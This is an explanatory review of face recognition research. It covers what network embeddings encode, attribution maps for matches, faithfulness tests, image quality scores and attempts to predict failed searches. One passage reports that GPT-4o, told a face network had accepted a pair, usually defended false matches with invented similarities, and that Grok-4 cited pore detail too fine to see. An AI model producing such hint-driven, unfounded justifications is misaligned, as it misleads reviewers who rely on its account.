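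No single number in the embedding represents sex or head angle. On average, identity explained 69.1% of the variation in each number, sex 0.45% and head angle 0.2%. The share for identity includes the share for sex, because each person in the data has only one sex. A formula can estimate sex and head angle by combining the small traces in many numbers, and an accurate estimate of head angle needed nearly half of the 512 numbers.

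Far fewer numbers are enough to recognise a person. With 16 picked at random, a same-person pair still scored higher than a different-person pair 95% of the time, and with only two it did so 72% of the time. Engineers therefore cannot learn what a network depends on by examining its numbers one by one, or remove information about sex from an embedding by deleting a few of them.

The layers before the embedding do contain single units that predict such properties well. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, searched every layer of a network for the unit that best predicted each of 40 properties. The best units for sex, glasses and hats were about 96% accurate. This is consistent with the results of Parde and colleagues, who examined only the last layer, because Diniz and Schwartz could choose from far more units. They also found that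 brightness, blur and mouth position became harder to predict in the deeper layers, so the network seems to discard some of that information.

Diniz and Schwartz conclude that the network uses glasses and hats as cues to identity. This is plausible, since many people wear the same glasses in most of their pictures. But predicting a property from a network does not prove that the property affects the match. To test that, someone would have to remove the glasses from a picture and see whether the match score changes.

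### Newer networks

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, repeated both kinds of study on more recent networks, including ArcFace and AdaFace. They first used pictures of 1,965 celebrities, labelled for 40 properties such as baldness, glasses and smiling. In all five networks they tested, properties that rarely changed between pictures of the same person had more effect on the distances between different people's embeddings. Sex and baldness therefore tended to matter more than a smile or an open mouth. The embeddings of men and women occupied visibly different regions in both FaceNet and ArcFace, so embeddings from newer networks also retain information about sex.

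These results are correlations, because celebrities who differ in sex usually also differ in hair and make-up. For a controlled test, the researchers used an image generator to create more than 120,000 pictures of 40 people who do not exist, changing one property at a time. They wanted to compare eight properties that have no common scale, so they ignored how far an edit moved the embedding and looked only at the direction. Their measure is

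E = average of (1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the directions in which the same small edit moves two nearby embeddings of one person. If the edit always moves them in the same direction, E is zero, and the researchers call the network sensitive to that property. If the directions have nothing in common, E is about 1, which they take as a sign that the network has learned to disregard the property.

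FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace were all most sensitive to age and head angle, and least sensitive to contrast and lighting. FaceNet was the most sensitive of the three to every property. This agrees with the 2018 finding that FaceNet tolerated little damage to pictures, although the two studies measured different things.

Dark photographs can still cause errors despite the low sensitivity to lighting, because no network can recover details that the camera did not record.

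The researchers also checked whether training changes E. They trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on generated pictures in which only one property varied, such as lighting, and then measured E again for all eight properties. E for each property rose most after training on pictures in which that property varied. This supports the idea that networks learn to disregard whatever varies often among the pictures of each person in their training set. It also makes it more plausible that FaceNet's weakness comes from a lack of difficult training pictures.

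Because E leaves out distance, it cannot show how many matches would fail after a change. A property could move every embedding in the same direction but too little to affect any decision. The difference between direction and distance may also explain an apparent conflict with a 2024 study, cited by Leroy and colleagues, that rebuilt faces from their embeddings and found that the jawline and facial proportions mattered more than expression or head angle. Head angle can have a consistent effect on an embedding and still make up only a small part of it. The importance of proportions also agrees with Strehle and colleagues' findings about spacing.

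*SCOUT* (2026) describes a way to avoid editing pictures altogether. The method looks for directions in the embedding space that correspond to properties people can name, and shifts an embedding along one of them:

x′ = (x + α·d) / ‖x + α·d‖

Here x is the original embedding, d is the chosen direction with length 1, and α sets the size of the shift. Dividing by the length keeps the new embedding on the same scale as the old one. The researchers then measure whether the named property has become stronger and how similar the new embedding is to the original. This method doesn't use an image editor, which could introduce unwanted changes. But the fall in similarity depends on the researchers' choice of α, and the shifted embedding may not correspond to any photograph a camera could take.

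### Where people and networks agree

The best systems outperform most people at comparing unfamiliar faces. In the ordinary tests used by Hancock and colleagues, people judged about 70% of the pairs correctly, while the two best systems were almost perfect. People do better with easier pictures. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites a human accuracy of 89.9% on another test, but treats this as the best people can do in ideal conditions, because both photographs of each person were taken in the same session.

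How researchers choose the pairs affects such comparisons. In the tests Hancock's group used, psychologists had picked pairs of strangers who looked alike to people, which put human participants at a disadvantage. In a police search, the software picks the strangers, so the reviewer sees the pairs that the software is most likely to get wrong.

People and software partly agree on which pairs of faces are hard. For each pair, Hancock and colleagues compared the systems' scores with the share of people who judged it correctly. The average rank correlation was 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The systems agreed more with one another, at 0.72 and 0.57 respectively. A correlation of 0.27 is too weak for people to reliably predict, by looking at faces, which strangers the software will confuse. Even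 at 0.57, one company's system can fail on a pair that another handles correctly.

Even this limited agreement can weaken human checks. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on pairs of faces from different people that an algorithm had wrongly matched at lower, medium and higher thresholds. Reviewers wrongly accepted between 8.5% and 21% of these pairs, and tended to have more trouble with those that passed a stricter threshold. They also recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person.

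Identical twins are difficult for both people and networks to tell apart. Strehle and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network did this about as well as the best human participants. Its similarity scores also correlated significantly with people's ratings in six of nine conditions. But people and the network may rely on different details. According to *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026), skin marks seem to be important when people tell twins apart. Many of these marks disappear when a system shrinks the picture.

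A person and a network can give similar answers using different information. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise pictures of horses by a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set. A person may give the same answers as this network, so comparing their answers would not reveal the difference.

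To find out which information people use, researchers generated faces with a known 3D shape and skin texture. Fourteen participants compared the faces with four colleagues they knew well. In each of 1,800 trials, a participant saw six faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6.

The researchers also trained five networks on about three million generated pictures. Three learned to tell people apart, one with the triplet loss and two by choosing from a list of identities. The other two were autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then generate a picture from those numbers. One reproduced the original picture, and the other produced a frontal view of the face, whatever its angle in the original. For each network, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted a participant's ratings from the embeddings.

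The autoencoders predicted the participants' ratings best, and the frontal-view version did slightly better than the other. The more accurately a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those made directly from the 3D shape of the face. Skin texture could not predict the ratings, so the participants seem to have relied mainly on shape. The networks trained to tell people apart contained less of this shape information, although their training was closest to that of commercial systems.

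A simple statistical summary of the pixels predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders. The summary did much worse when the researchers turned the faces 30 degrees to the side, a change that the frontal-view network handled well. A model can therefore match human judgements on one set of pictures and fail on another. The experiment is a limited guide to police work because none of the networks was a deployed system, and because the participants judged familiar colleagues from memory, whereas a police reviewer compares photographs of strangers.

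In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) showed 78 participants an original face and two edited versions, and asked which version looked more like the original. The proportions of the face and the height of the forehead influenced the answers more than the size of the mouth or the colour of the lips. White and Asian participants gave more weight to these proportions when they judged faces from their own group, and more to skin colour and the shape of the cheeks when they judged faces from the other group. Each edited face combined 3 to 15 changes, so the researchers had to separate the effects of these changes statistically.

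People are therefore poor at predicting the errors of a particular system. Most of the commercial systems still accepted a match after a face's apparent sex was changed, which most people would expect to prevent one. Several algorithms often failed when the person blinked, which most people would expect to make no difference.

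## Maps that show which parts of an image drove a match

People are poor at guessing what a face network responds to, so researchers have written software that produces attribution maps. An attribution map colours each part of an image by how much it affected the network's output, usually red for strong influence and blue for weak. Good maps identify pixels that affected the score for one pair of photographs, but it is much less clear whether they help people predict which other photographs the network will get wrong.

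### Why matching needs its own methods

Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, networks that pick a label such as "dog" from a fixed list. These methods estimate which pixels raised the score for "dog". A face recognition network gives no label, and there is no score until the software compares two embeddings. The parts of a photograph that drive a match therefore depend on the photograph it is compared with. A man's picture may match one portrait mainly because of the nose and mouth, but match another because of the eyes and forehead if he is wearing a scarf in it.

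Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) argue in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* that an explanation method should mark the similar regions if the system accepts a pair of faces and the dissimilar regions if it rejects the pair. Most earlier methods could explain only matches.

### Covering parts of the picture

Their own method, CorrRISE, works with any system that returns a similarity score. To explain the score for photographs A and B, it picks ten squares of 30 by 30 pixels at random positions on A and darkens each by a random amount. Together, the squares cover about half of a 112 by 112 pixel image. The network computes an embedding of the darkened A, and CorrRISE records its similarity to the embedding of the unaltered B.

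After 500 rounds with different patches, CorrRISE has 500 scores and a record of how dark each pixel was in each round. It then calculates the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score. A pixel goes on the map of similar regions if the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, and on the map of dissimilar regions if the score tends to be higher when it is dark. CorrRISE repeats these steps with the two photographs swapped to produce the maps for B.

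CorrRISE never covers both pictures at once, because a system may then accept two different people as the same person, as happened in NIST's test when both pictures showed people in face masks.

On ordinary pairs, the maps of similar regions mostly marked the eyes, nose and mouth, but one match depended more on the cheeks. In two cases where the network wrongly matched different people, the maps marked the nose and mouth, more faintly than in genuine matches, and showed no strongly dissimilar region. Someone investigating the error could see where the network found the resemblance but not what the two noses had in common, which they would need to know to find other people the network might confuse in the same way.

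### Following the score back to the pixels

Other methods use gradients computed from the network's internals. A gradient shows, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Grad-CAM, a widely used older method, combines gradients with the activations (output values) of one of the network's last layers. In a typical face network that layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and Grad-CAM stretches the 49 results over the whole picture. Stretching them makes sense only if each cell depends on the pixels directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) found in *FAME* that this was roughly true in a shallow network but not in deeper ones, where cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. A Grad-CAM map can therefore mark the forehead when the information came from the nose.

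Their method, also called FAME, avoids the grid by changing the pixels themselves. It starts with the probe image x and repeats one small step 500 times:

x ← x − η · g / max|g|

Here g is the gradient of the similarity score, max|g| is its largest value at any pixel, and η is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. In each round, the most influential pixel changes by one step and the others change by less, always in the direction that lowers the score. FAME then subtracts the original image from the result, ignores whether pixels became lighter or darker, and blurs the differences so that single pixels merge into regions. It marks the areas that changed most as similar. A second run, which raises the score, marks dissimilar areas, though Zhang and Günther doubt that this always makes sense for images of two different people.

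The 500 steps come from a technique for fooling networks, so the map shows the parts of the image where the match is easiest to break, which may not be the parts that produced it. FAME is also slow, and it needs access to the network's internals, which vendors rarely give to outsiders.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

In a deletion test, researchers remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how quickly the match score falls. The scores below are invented examples for a genuine pair, with a threshold of 0.40.

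| Pixels removed | Following map A | Following map B | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Map A is the most faithful, because removing the 20% of pixels it ranks highest is enough to break the match, compared with 30% for Map B and 40% for random removal. An insertion test does the reverse. It starts with a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, and the best map is the one that restores the score with the fewest pixels.

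Researchers summarise the results differently, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) measures the share of pixels removed before the score falls below the threshold, while other studies average the score or the system's accuracy over all the steps. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends the tests to searches by measuring how often the right person still appears among the top candidates.

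Zhang and Günther used average accuracy and tested three networks on three sets of photographs. AR Face contains people in sunglasses and scarves, SCface has pictures from indoor surveillance cameras at three distances, and CFP pairs frontal portraits with other frontal or profile views. The table gives the largest network's results in per cent. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores for insertion.

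| Photographs | Deletion: FAME | Deletion: CorrRISE | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: FAME | Insertion: CorrRISE | Insertion: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 56.1 | 58.4 | 72.6 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 77.9 |
| Scarf | 55.1 | 55.5 | 69.5 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 80.5 |
| Surveillance, close | 58.1 | 58.6 | 71.3 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| Surveillance, medium | 57.2 | 57.4 | 67.6 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 69.9 |
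| Surveillance, far | 52.7 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 58.8 | 54.4 |
| Frontal and profile | 55.8 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 85.2 |

FAME clearly beats Grad-CAM, but it mostly leads CorrRISE by about a point or less, and CorrRISE has the better deletion score on the far surveillance pictures. All five methods in the study had deletion scores between 51.4 and 54.5 on those pictures. Accuracy on them collapses after almost any removal, so the test barely separates good maps from bad ones on the images that most resemble a difficult police probe.

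These tests also provide little information about false matches. When pixels are removed, a system tends to reject every pair, so its accuracy falls because it rejects genuine ones. Lu and colleagues measured only genuine pairs in their own tests, which put CorrRISE ahead of six other methods.

Deletion tests have the same weakness as the experiment on covered eyebrows, because a face with parts blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. Gradient methods also often mark scattered points, which can make their test results uneven, so *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) blurs every map before testing it.

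Maps can also be checked on pictures in which a known region has been altered. If a scarf hides the mouth in one picture, the map should not show the mouth as a reason for the match. In an example from AR Face, FAME marked the eyes and forehead as similar and the covered area as dissimilar. CorrRISE likewise marked masks, and in one case another person's face, as dissimilar. These examples are encouraging, but they establish only where the covering was, and the network might still have responded to the covering itself. A stricter test would replace only the nose in a picture, measure how far the score fell, and check whether the map attributed that fall to the nose. The edited portraits that Strehle and colleagues made to compare features with spacing would suit this test well.

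Some methods barely beat chance on some measures. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with a map of random values. On an easy benchmark, one gradient method had an insertion score of 0.660, against 0.658 for the random map, although its deletion score was much better (0.481 against 0.658, where lower is better). Another method did well on both measures, but it had to run the network 2,260 times for each map.

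Ozturk and colleagues therefore built a network that needs no separate explanation. It cuts each face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, computes an embedding for each patch, and averages them to get the embedding of the face. Apart from a scaling factor, the similarity of two faces is then the sum of 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons between the patches of one face and those of the other, so it is easy to see which patches contributed most. The network's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was about the same as ArcFace's 95.1%, and a version with five larger patches reached 95.7%. The method gives the exact contribution of each patch but doesn't show what the network responds to inside it.

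### Which levels of detail mattered

*Beyond Spatial Explanations* (Huber and Damer, 2024) explains individual matches by spatial frequency, which separates coarse shading from fine texture. A map of image regions cannot show which of these a match depended on. The later study of ethnic groups used the same division into coarse and fine detail.

As in that study, their software deletes one narrow band at a time from both photographs and records the size of the change in the score. It then scales the results to add up to 1 and draws them as a bar chart. A second chart keeps the sign of each change to show whether the band raised or lowered the similarity.

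In two pairs of sharp photographs, each pair showing one person, frequency bands in the lower half of the range had the most influence and the finest detail had little. Huber and Damer then removed fine detail by shrinking pictures to a quarter of their width and height and enlarging them again. Influence shifted further towards the low frequencies, whether both pictures were blurred or only one was. This is to be expected, because fine detail in a good mugshot is of no use if the probe has none to compare it with.

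Only a handful of example pairs support this finding, and the blur was artificial. The bars always add up to 1, so a low band's bar can grow just because the high bands' bars have shrunk, even if the network depends on the low band no more than before.

The researchers tested the method more widely, on 6,000 pairs and two networks. Error rates rose faster when they deleted bands in the order the charts gave than in random order. But random order is a weak baseline. Deleting the lowest bands first for every pair might have raised error rates just as fast, in which case the individual charts would add nothing to the general rule that coarse detail matters most.

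### Patterns specific to one person

If a network recognised each person by a characteristic part of the face, maps of old photographs could help predict which new ones it would fail to match. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, looked for such patterns in pictures of 1,000 celebrities, using nine public networks. Their method, LEAM, multiplies the activations in a network's early layers by the gradients and keeps the positive results. Early layers have finer grids, so the maps are more precise than Grad-CAM's.

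The researchers measured the overlap between maps on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For two pictures of the same person, the average overlap was between 0.20 and 0.57, depending on the network and layer. For two different people, it was between 0.04 and 0.13. Covering the 1% of pixels that LEAM ranked highest lowered similarity scores by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random pixels. These pixels came from a single network's map, but covering them lowered the scores of all the other networks too.

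The difference in overlap may exaggerate how specific the patterns are to each person. The researchers describe aligning each person's pictures with a reference picture of that person, but mention no such step for pictures of different people. Photographs of one person may also share glasses or a hairstyle. Maps for the same person still varied widely. For one celebrity, the nose accounted for 4% of the most important pixels in one map and 44% in another, so a rule such as "this man's matches depend on his nose" would fail for many of his photographs.

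### Asking a chatbot for the reason

A written explanation of a match is easier to read than a coloured map. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's general chatbot model, to explain the decisions of the face network AdaFace. They used 200 pairs of photographs and worded the question in three ways. The first gave AdaFace's score and decision and asked for the reason. The second gave the score and attributed it to "a face recognition model". The third asked whether the two pictures showed the same person, without mentioning a score. The table shows how many of the chatbot's answers were correct.

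| AdaFace's decision | Score and decision given | Score given | Neither given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false matches | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| 50 missed matches | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 100 correct decisions | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When told that AdaFace had accepted a pair, the chatbot usually defended the error. For one false match, it cited matching eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. Asked neutrally about the same pair, it listed differences in the jawline, brows, nose width and even eye spacing.

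The chatbot could not report what AdaFace did in either answer, because it saw only the photographs and, in some cases, the score, and had no access to the network's layers or embeddings. A newer chatbot might be less influenced by the hint, but it would also lack this access. The answer to the neutral question is better described as a second opinion, which can be useful if it is independent, although Sony and colleagues consider such text valuable for explaining results after the fact.

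It is uncertain how useful GPT-4o is for matching faces. On 4,000 harder pairs, it was right in 74% of cases if its 221 refusals count as errors and 79% if they are excluded, compared with 42% for AdaFace. But the researchers chose these pairs because they were difficult for AdaFace, which had got all 2,000 different-person pairs wrong. Combining the two systems' scores on a broader sample of more than 24,000 pairs did not improve accuracy.

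Fluent detail makes such accounts persuasive. Grok-4, a chatbot from xAI, supported one of its answers by citing the fineness of a man's pores, which are barely visible in the small images that face networks process. Maps can mislead in a similar way. A red patch over the nose and eyes looks right to most people, but a method that always marked the centre of the picture would produce one for any network. Lu and colleagues tested CorrRISE for this problem by replacing a trained network's settings with random ones, and its maps became meaningless, as they should. Zhang and Günther count it in FAME's favour that its maps "better follow our intuition", but this is weak evidence because intuition often fails to predict what a face network will accept.

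### From one explained match to the next error

Maps could help predict failures by revealing a cause that other photographs share. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police database, a small face in the background caused a few false recognitions. A map that marked the background in red would show this at once, and an operator could then check every probe for extra faces.

Knowing which region drove a match can also help predict when a system will fail. Ozturk and colleagues trained separate networks on single parts of the face. On pairs in which beards and moustaches varied, a network that saw only the top centre of the picture was 93.7% accurate, compared with 88.2% for one that saw only the bottom centre. With frontal and profile views, the bottom-centre network did better, at 98.8% against 95.8%. If maps show that a system depends heavily on the mouth and chin,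 it will probably make more errors when people grow beards.

The evidence against using these maps to predict errors is stronger. A map needs both photographs, so it cannot predict an error before they are compared. The marked regions are also too common to serve as a warning, because both false and correct matches tend to depend on the centre of the face. Suppose that the nose and mouth dominate the maps of 80% of false matches and 60% of correct ones, and that one accepted match in 1,000 is false. A rule that flagged every match with such a map would flag about 600 in every 1,000, and only about one in 750 of those would be false.

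Ozturk and colleagues came close to testing whether maps can prevent errors. Blurring the most important regions sharply lowered the scores of different-person pairs, but it had a similar effect on same-person pairs, so it would not help tell the two apart. They then blurred the least important regions of same-person pairs to try to recover missed matches. Some scores rose, typically when the blur covered hair, but the share of missed matches stayed the same.

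None of these studies tested whether maps could predict errors on new photographs. A fair test would derive a rule from the maps of known errors, apply it to photographs of different people, and compare the error rates of flagged and unflagged pairs. The rule would also have to predict errors better than a simple check, made without maps, for blur, darkness and a turned head.

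## Predicting which images will fail

An operator can use a face image quality score before a search because software computes it from a single picture, whereas an attribution map needs both photographs. A low score means the system will probably fail to match the picture with others of the same person. Quality scores identify many of the worst pictures but are little help in predicting false matches. In principle, someone who knew what information a network depends on could predict both missed and false matches, but this takes four difficult steps.

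### The standard and its open software

The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 covers how software should measure the quality of a face image. Its free reference program, OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), is a project of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. According to the web page *Face Image Quality Assessment*, OFIQ produces a unified quality score, a whole number from 0 to 100 that should predict how well a system will recognise the picture. It also produces component scores for single properties, such as head angle or how neutral the expression is.

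Component scores are useful because they show what to fix. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a passport photograph with a turned head, an open mouth, an uneven background and glasses. The software can immediately ask the person to face forward, close their mouth, change the background and take off the glasses.

How well programs detect such defects depends on the defect and the program. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, added known amounts of motion blur to sharp mugshots and checked whether 11 algorithms ranked the pictures correctly by blur. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.91, where 1 means a perfect order. But even with a perfect measure of blur, an operator would not know how much blur a particular recognition system can tolerate.

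### A score based on the network's own stability

Learned scores avoid this problem by using a recognition network to judge the picture. One approach uses the length of the embedding as a quality score. Most systems compare only the angle between two embeddings, so the length can carry other information. MagFace, a network from 2021, was trained to give long embeddings to pictures that are easy to recognise and short ones to difficult pictures.

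SER-FIQ, which Philipp Terhörst and colleagues published in 2020, measures how stable the embedding is. The software runs the same picture through the network many times, for example 100. Each time it switches off a different random selection of the network's units, so it gets 100 slightly different embeddings of one picture. It then measures the distance between every two of them, which makes 4,950 distances, and computes

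q = 2 / (1 + exp(D)), where D = (2 / m²) · (sum of all the distances)

Here m is the number of runs. With 100 runs, D is almost exactly the average distance. If all the embeddings are identical, D is zero and the quality score q is 1. An average distance of 0.2 gives a score of 0.90, and one of 0.6 gives 0.71.

The method assumes that a clear picture contains plenty of evidence of who the person is, so the network produces nearly the same embedding even when some of its units are missing. When a face is blurred or half-covered, the embedding depends on a few weak cues, and losing some of them changes it a lot. The method doesn't need pictures labeled as good or bad, and its score is specific to the network that will do the matching.

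But a stable embedding does not guarantee a correct match. If a network places all very blurred faces close to the same point, their embeddings could be stable but useless for telling people apart. SER-FIQ also needs access to the network's internals, which police forces and shops seldom have.

### What happens when the worst pictures are discarded

Researchers usually test a quality score with an error-versus-discard curve. They discard the pictures with the lowest scores, a few at a time, and recalculate the false non-match rate for the rest. Suppose a system makes 10,000 comparisons between pictures of the same person and misses 200 of them, or 2%. The table shows results for an invented quality score.

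| Comparisons discarded | Misses among them | Misses left | False non-match rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 of 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 50 | 150 of 9,800 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 90 | 110 of 9,500 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 80 of 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 140 | 60 of 8,000 | 0.8% |

A perfect score would remove all the misses with the first 200 discards, while a random one would leave the error rate at 2% however many comparisons were discarded. The invented score is useful, because discarding the worst 1,000 comparisons more than halves the error rate. But 880 of those 1,000 would have been correct matches, and 80 misses remain among pictures the score rated acceptable.

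Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the setting. At a passport desk, a new photograph takes a few seconds, so 880 unnecessary retakes may be acceptable to avoid 120 misses. A detective with only one frame from a security camera cannot retake it, and discarding it means giving up a search that would probably have worked if the person was in the gallery.

Wani, Babnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Error-vs-Discard Characteristic*, criticise how researchers use these curves to compare methods. Two quality scores discard different pictures, so their error rates come from different test sets. Researchers also commonly reset the threshold after each discard to keep the false match rate constant. When Wani and colleagues applied the reset thresholds to the full set of pictures, the false match rate was often several hundred per cent away from its target. Systems in use normally keep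 one threshold, so such curves can describe a setup that isn't used in practice.

In a comparison of 15 quality methods on five datasets with four recognition networks, keeping the threshold fixed hardly changed the order of the methods, so resetting it seems to matter little for deciding which is best. Using a test that discards no pictures made more difference. This test counts the errors each picture is involved in, ranks the pictures by that count, and measures how well the ranking agrees with the quality scores. Recent methods with good discard curves often did considerably worse on it. One possible reason is that a method can get a good curve by finding a few terrible pictures, even if it ranks the rest poorly.

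### NIST's results for quality scores

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* compares pictures from airport immigration desks with good application photographs. It uses 15 accurate recognition algorithms from different developers, with thresholds set to give a false non-match rate of 1%. It then discards the 1% or 5% of desk pictures with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the rate. If the scores predicted failures perfectly, discarding the lowest 1% would reduce the rate to zero.

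Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports that the company had the best result in August 2025, a miss rate of 0.30% after discarding 5% of the pictures. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons with 100 misses would become 9,500 comparisons with about 29. The 500 pictures discarded for their quality scores would include about 71 that caused misses and 429 that were usable.

Quality scores are improving only gradually, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume*. In September 2025, algorithms from 2022 were still among the top five in several categories.

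Scores are best at finding the very worst pictures. NIST reports that they remove a smaller share of the errors when the threshold is strict enough to reject 5% of genuine pairs than when it rejects 0.5%. They also did worse on pictures from unsupervised kiosks, where pose, light and background vary more. NIST discards 20% of the kiosk pictures in its ranking, and some misses still remain.

NIST averages the errors of 15 algorithms, so quality scores rank higher in its test if they identify images that cause errors in most algorithms. A weakness in a single algorithm would barely affect the average. If only one product fails when people close their eyes, a quality score could rank near the top without detecting the problem.

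### Why quality scores give little warning of false matches

One bad picture can cause a missed match, but a false match depends on who the two people are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out the goals of NIST's programme in *Face Recognition Quality Assessment*. Wayman (2021) quotes them as saying that quality algorithms have to predict false negatives, and that the similarity between faces is a property of the pair of images.

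A perfect portrait of an identical twin should get an excellent quality score. It will match other pictures of her, and probably pictures of her sister too. Having the sister in the gallery therefore raises the risk of a false match without changing the portrait's quality score.

Gallery size has the same effect for unrelated people. A picture that rarely causes a false match in a search of 10,000 strangers may almost always cause one in a search of 19 million, so no number computed from the picture alone can correctly predict the chance of a false match in both searches.

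Henniger (2023), of the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD, describes a measure of an image's usefulness that includes comparisons with strangers. It is the difference between the image's average score against other people and its average score against the same person, divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. But false matches come from the few most similar strangers, who have little effect on an average over thousands of people, so two images with the same average can have very different risks of a false match.

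Some false matches come from bad pictures, such as overexposed ones (Grother, 2021), and a quality score could warn of these matches. It would not help with the large demographic differences in false match rates, because NIST measured those differences on high-quality portraits.

A low quality score is more useful when police search without a threshold, because a poor probe makes an innocent lookalike more likely to head the list. A low score might therefore have been a warning in Robert Dillon's case, where the probe was an officer's photograph of a screen. But the score would have reflected only the quality of the probe, and Dillon came first because he was in the gallery and looked like the suspect.

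### A predictor trained on failed searches

Researchers can collect the searches that one system got wrong and train software to recognise the images involved, instead of measuring image quality in general. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, did this for an ArcFace network, using 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people, most of them celebrities.

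For each photograph, the network searched a line-up of six pictures, made up of one more picture of the same person and the five pictures of other people that it rated most similar. Those five make the line-up hard for its size. The search succeeded if the network ranked the right person first, which ArcFace did in 89.5% of the line-ups and the older FaceNet in 73.0%.

To train the predictor, Norman and Farid used about 245,000 pictures and first removed those with extreme blur, darkness or brightness, unnatural poses or fully hidden faces. This excluded the easiest cases. With the remaining pictures, 12.5% of line-ups failed.

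The software described each picture with 810 numbers. Of these, 768 came from a general image-recognition network, and the other 42 were simple measurements of light, contrast, noise, sharpness, texture and the position and angle of the face. Twenty small models then estimated the chance of failure. The researchers tuned half of them to avoid false alarms and half to find as many failures as possible, then combined the two groups' estimates into one prediction.

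On 48,965 pictures kept out of training, 91.6% of the predicted failures were real (the precision), and the predictor found 51.8% of all the failures (the recall). The next table shows the numbers behind these percentages. The paper gives the first row, and the second follows from the recall and the size of the test set.

| | Search failed | Search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected a failure | 3,178 | 292 |
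| Predictor expected success | about 2,960 | about 42,500 |

This is much better than chance, because picking images at random would give a precision of 12.5%. But the high precision depends partly on how common failures were. If only 1% of searches failed and the predictor made mistakes at the same rates, it would correctly flag about 520 failures in 100,000 searches and wrongly flag about 675 successes, so its precision would fall to 43%.

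The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures. Norman and Farid do not mention keeping each person's pictures in only one of the two sets, so the predictor may have learned which celebrities are hard to recognise. They warn that results may differ on surveillance footage, and that the predictor would need retraining for any other recognition network.

### Corrections that broke working searches

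Norman and Farid wanted to predict failures so they could repair the pictures. They tried software that turns a face towards the camera, followed by a program that restores detail. Applying both to every line-up picture lowered ArcFace's accuracy from 89.5% to 77.8% and FaceNet's from 73.0% to 68.7%. Another program, which rebuilds the face in 3D, lowered ArcFace's accuracy to 43.4% when used alone. The corrected pictures often looked better to people, but the software had removed or distorted details that the network used.

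The paper gives conflicting figures for how many successful searches the correction broke. The text says 60%, but that cannot be right for all ArcFace line-ups if overall accuracy was still 77.8%. Since the correction fixed 31.9% of the failed searches, it can have broken only about 17% of the successful ones. The same calculation for FaceNet agrees with the paper's reported figure of 21.5%. Whether the ArcFace figure is 60% or 17%, correcting every picture broke more searches than it fixed.

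Correcting only the pictures that the predictor flagged should avoid most of this damage. Norman and Farid report 92.8% accuracy for this approach, but that is what ArcFace would reach if the software corrected every failed search and left every successful one alone. In the predictor's own test, the correction fixed 221 failed searches and broke 31 successful ones, a net gain of 190 out of almost 49,000, or about 0.4 percentage points. Predicting a failure is therefore easier than repairing it. As the researchers also suggest, the prediction may be more useful as a warning to a human examiner.

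### Five kinds of failure in surveillance video

A trained predictor outputs a probability but does not identify the condition that causes the failure. Narayan and Patel (2026) instead examined errors one by one in *FaceMoE*. Their network, which they adapted to low-resolution pictures, sends each patch of a face to two of three specialised sub-networks. On BRIAR, a difficult collection of surveillance video, this design raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 55.6% to 71.3%.

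They found five situations behind the remaining errors. Some faces were smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels. In other cases the head was turned or tilted by more than 60 degrees, or a mask, cap or scarf covered much of the face. Heat shimmer and motion blur distorted some of the long-range video. In some sequences the person never faced the camera, so the network had no frontal view.

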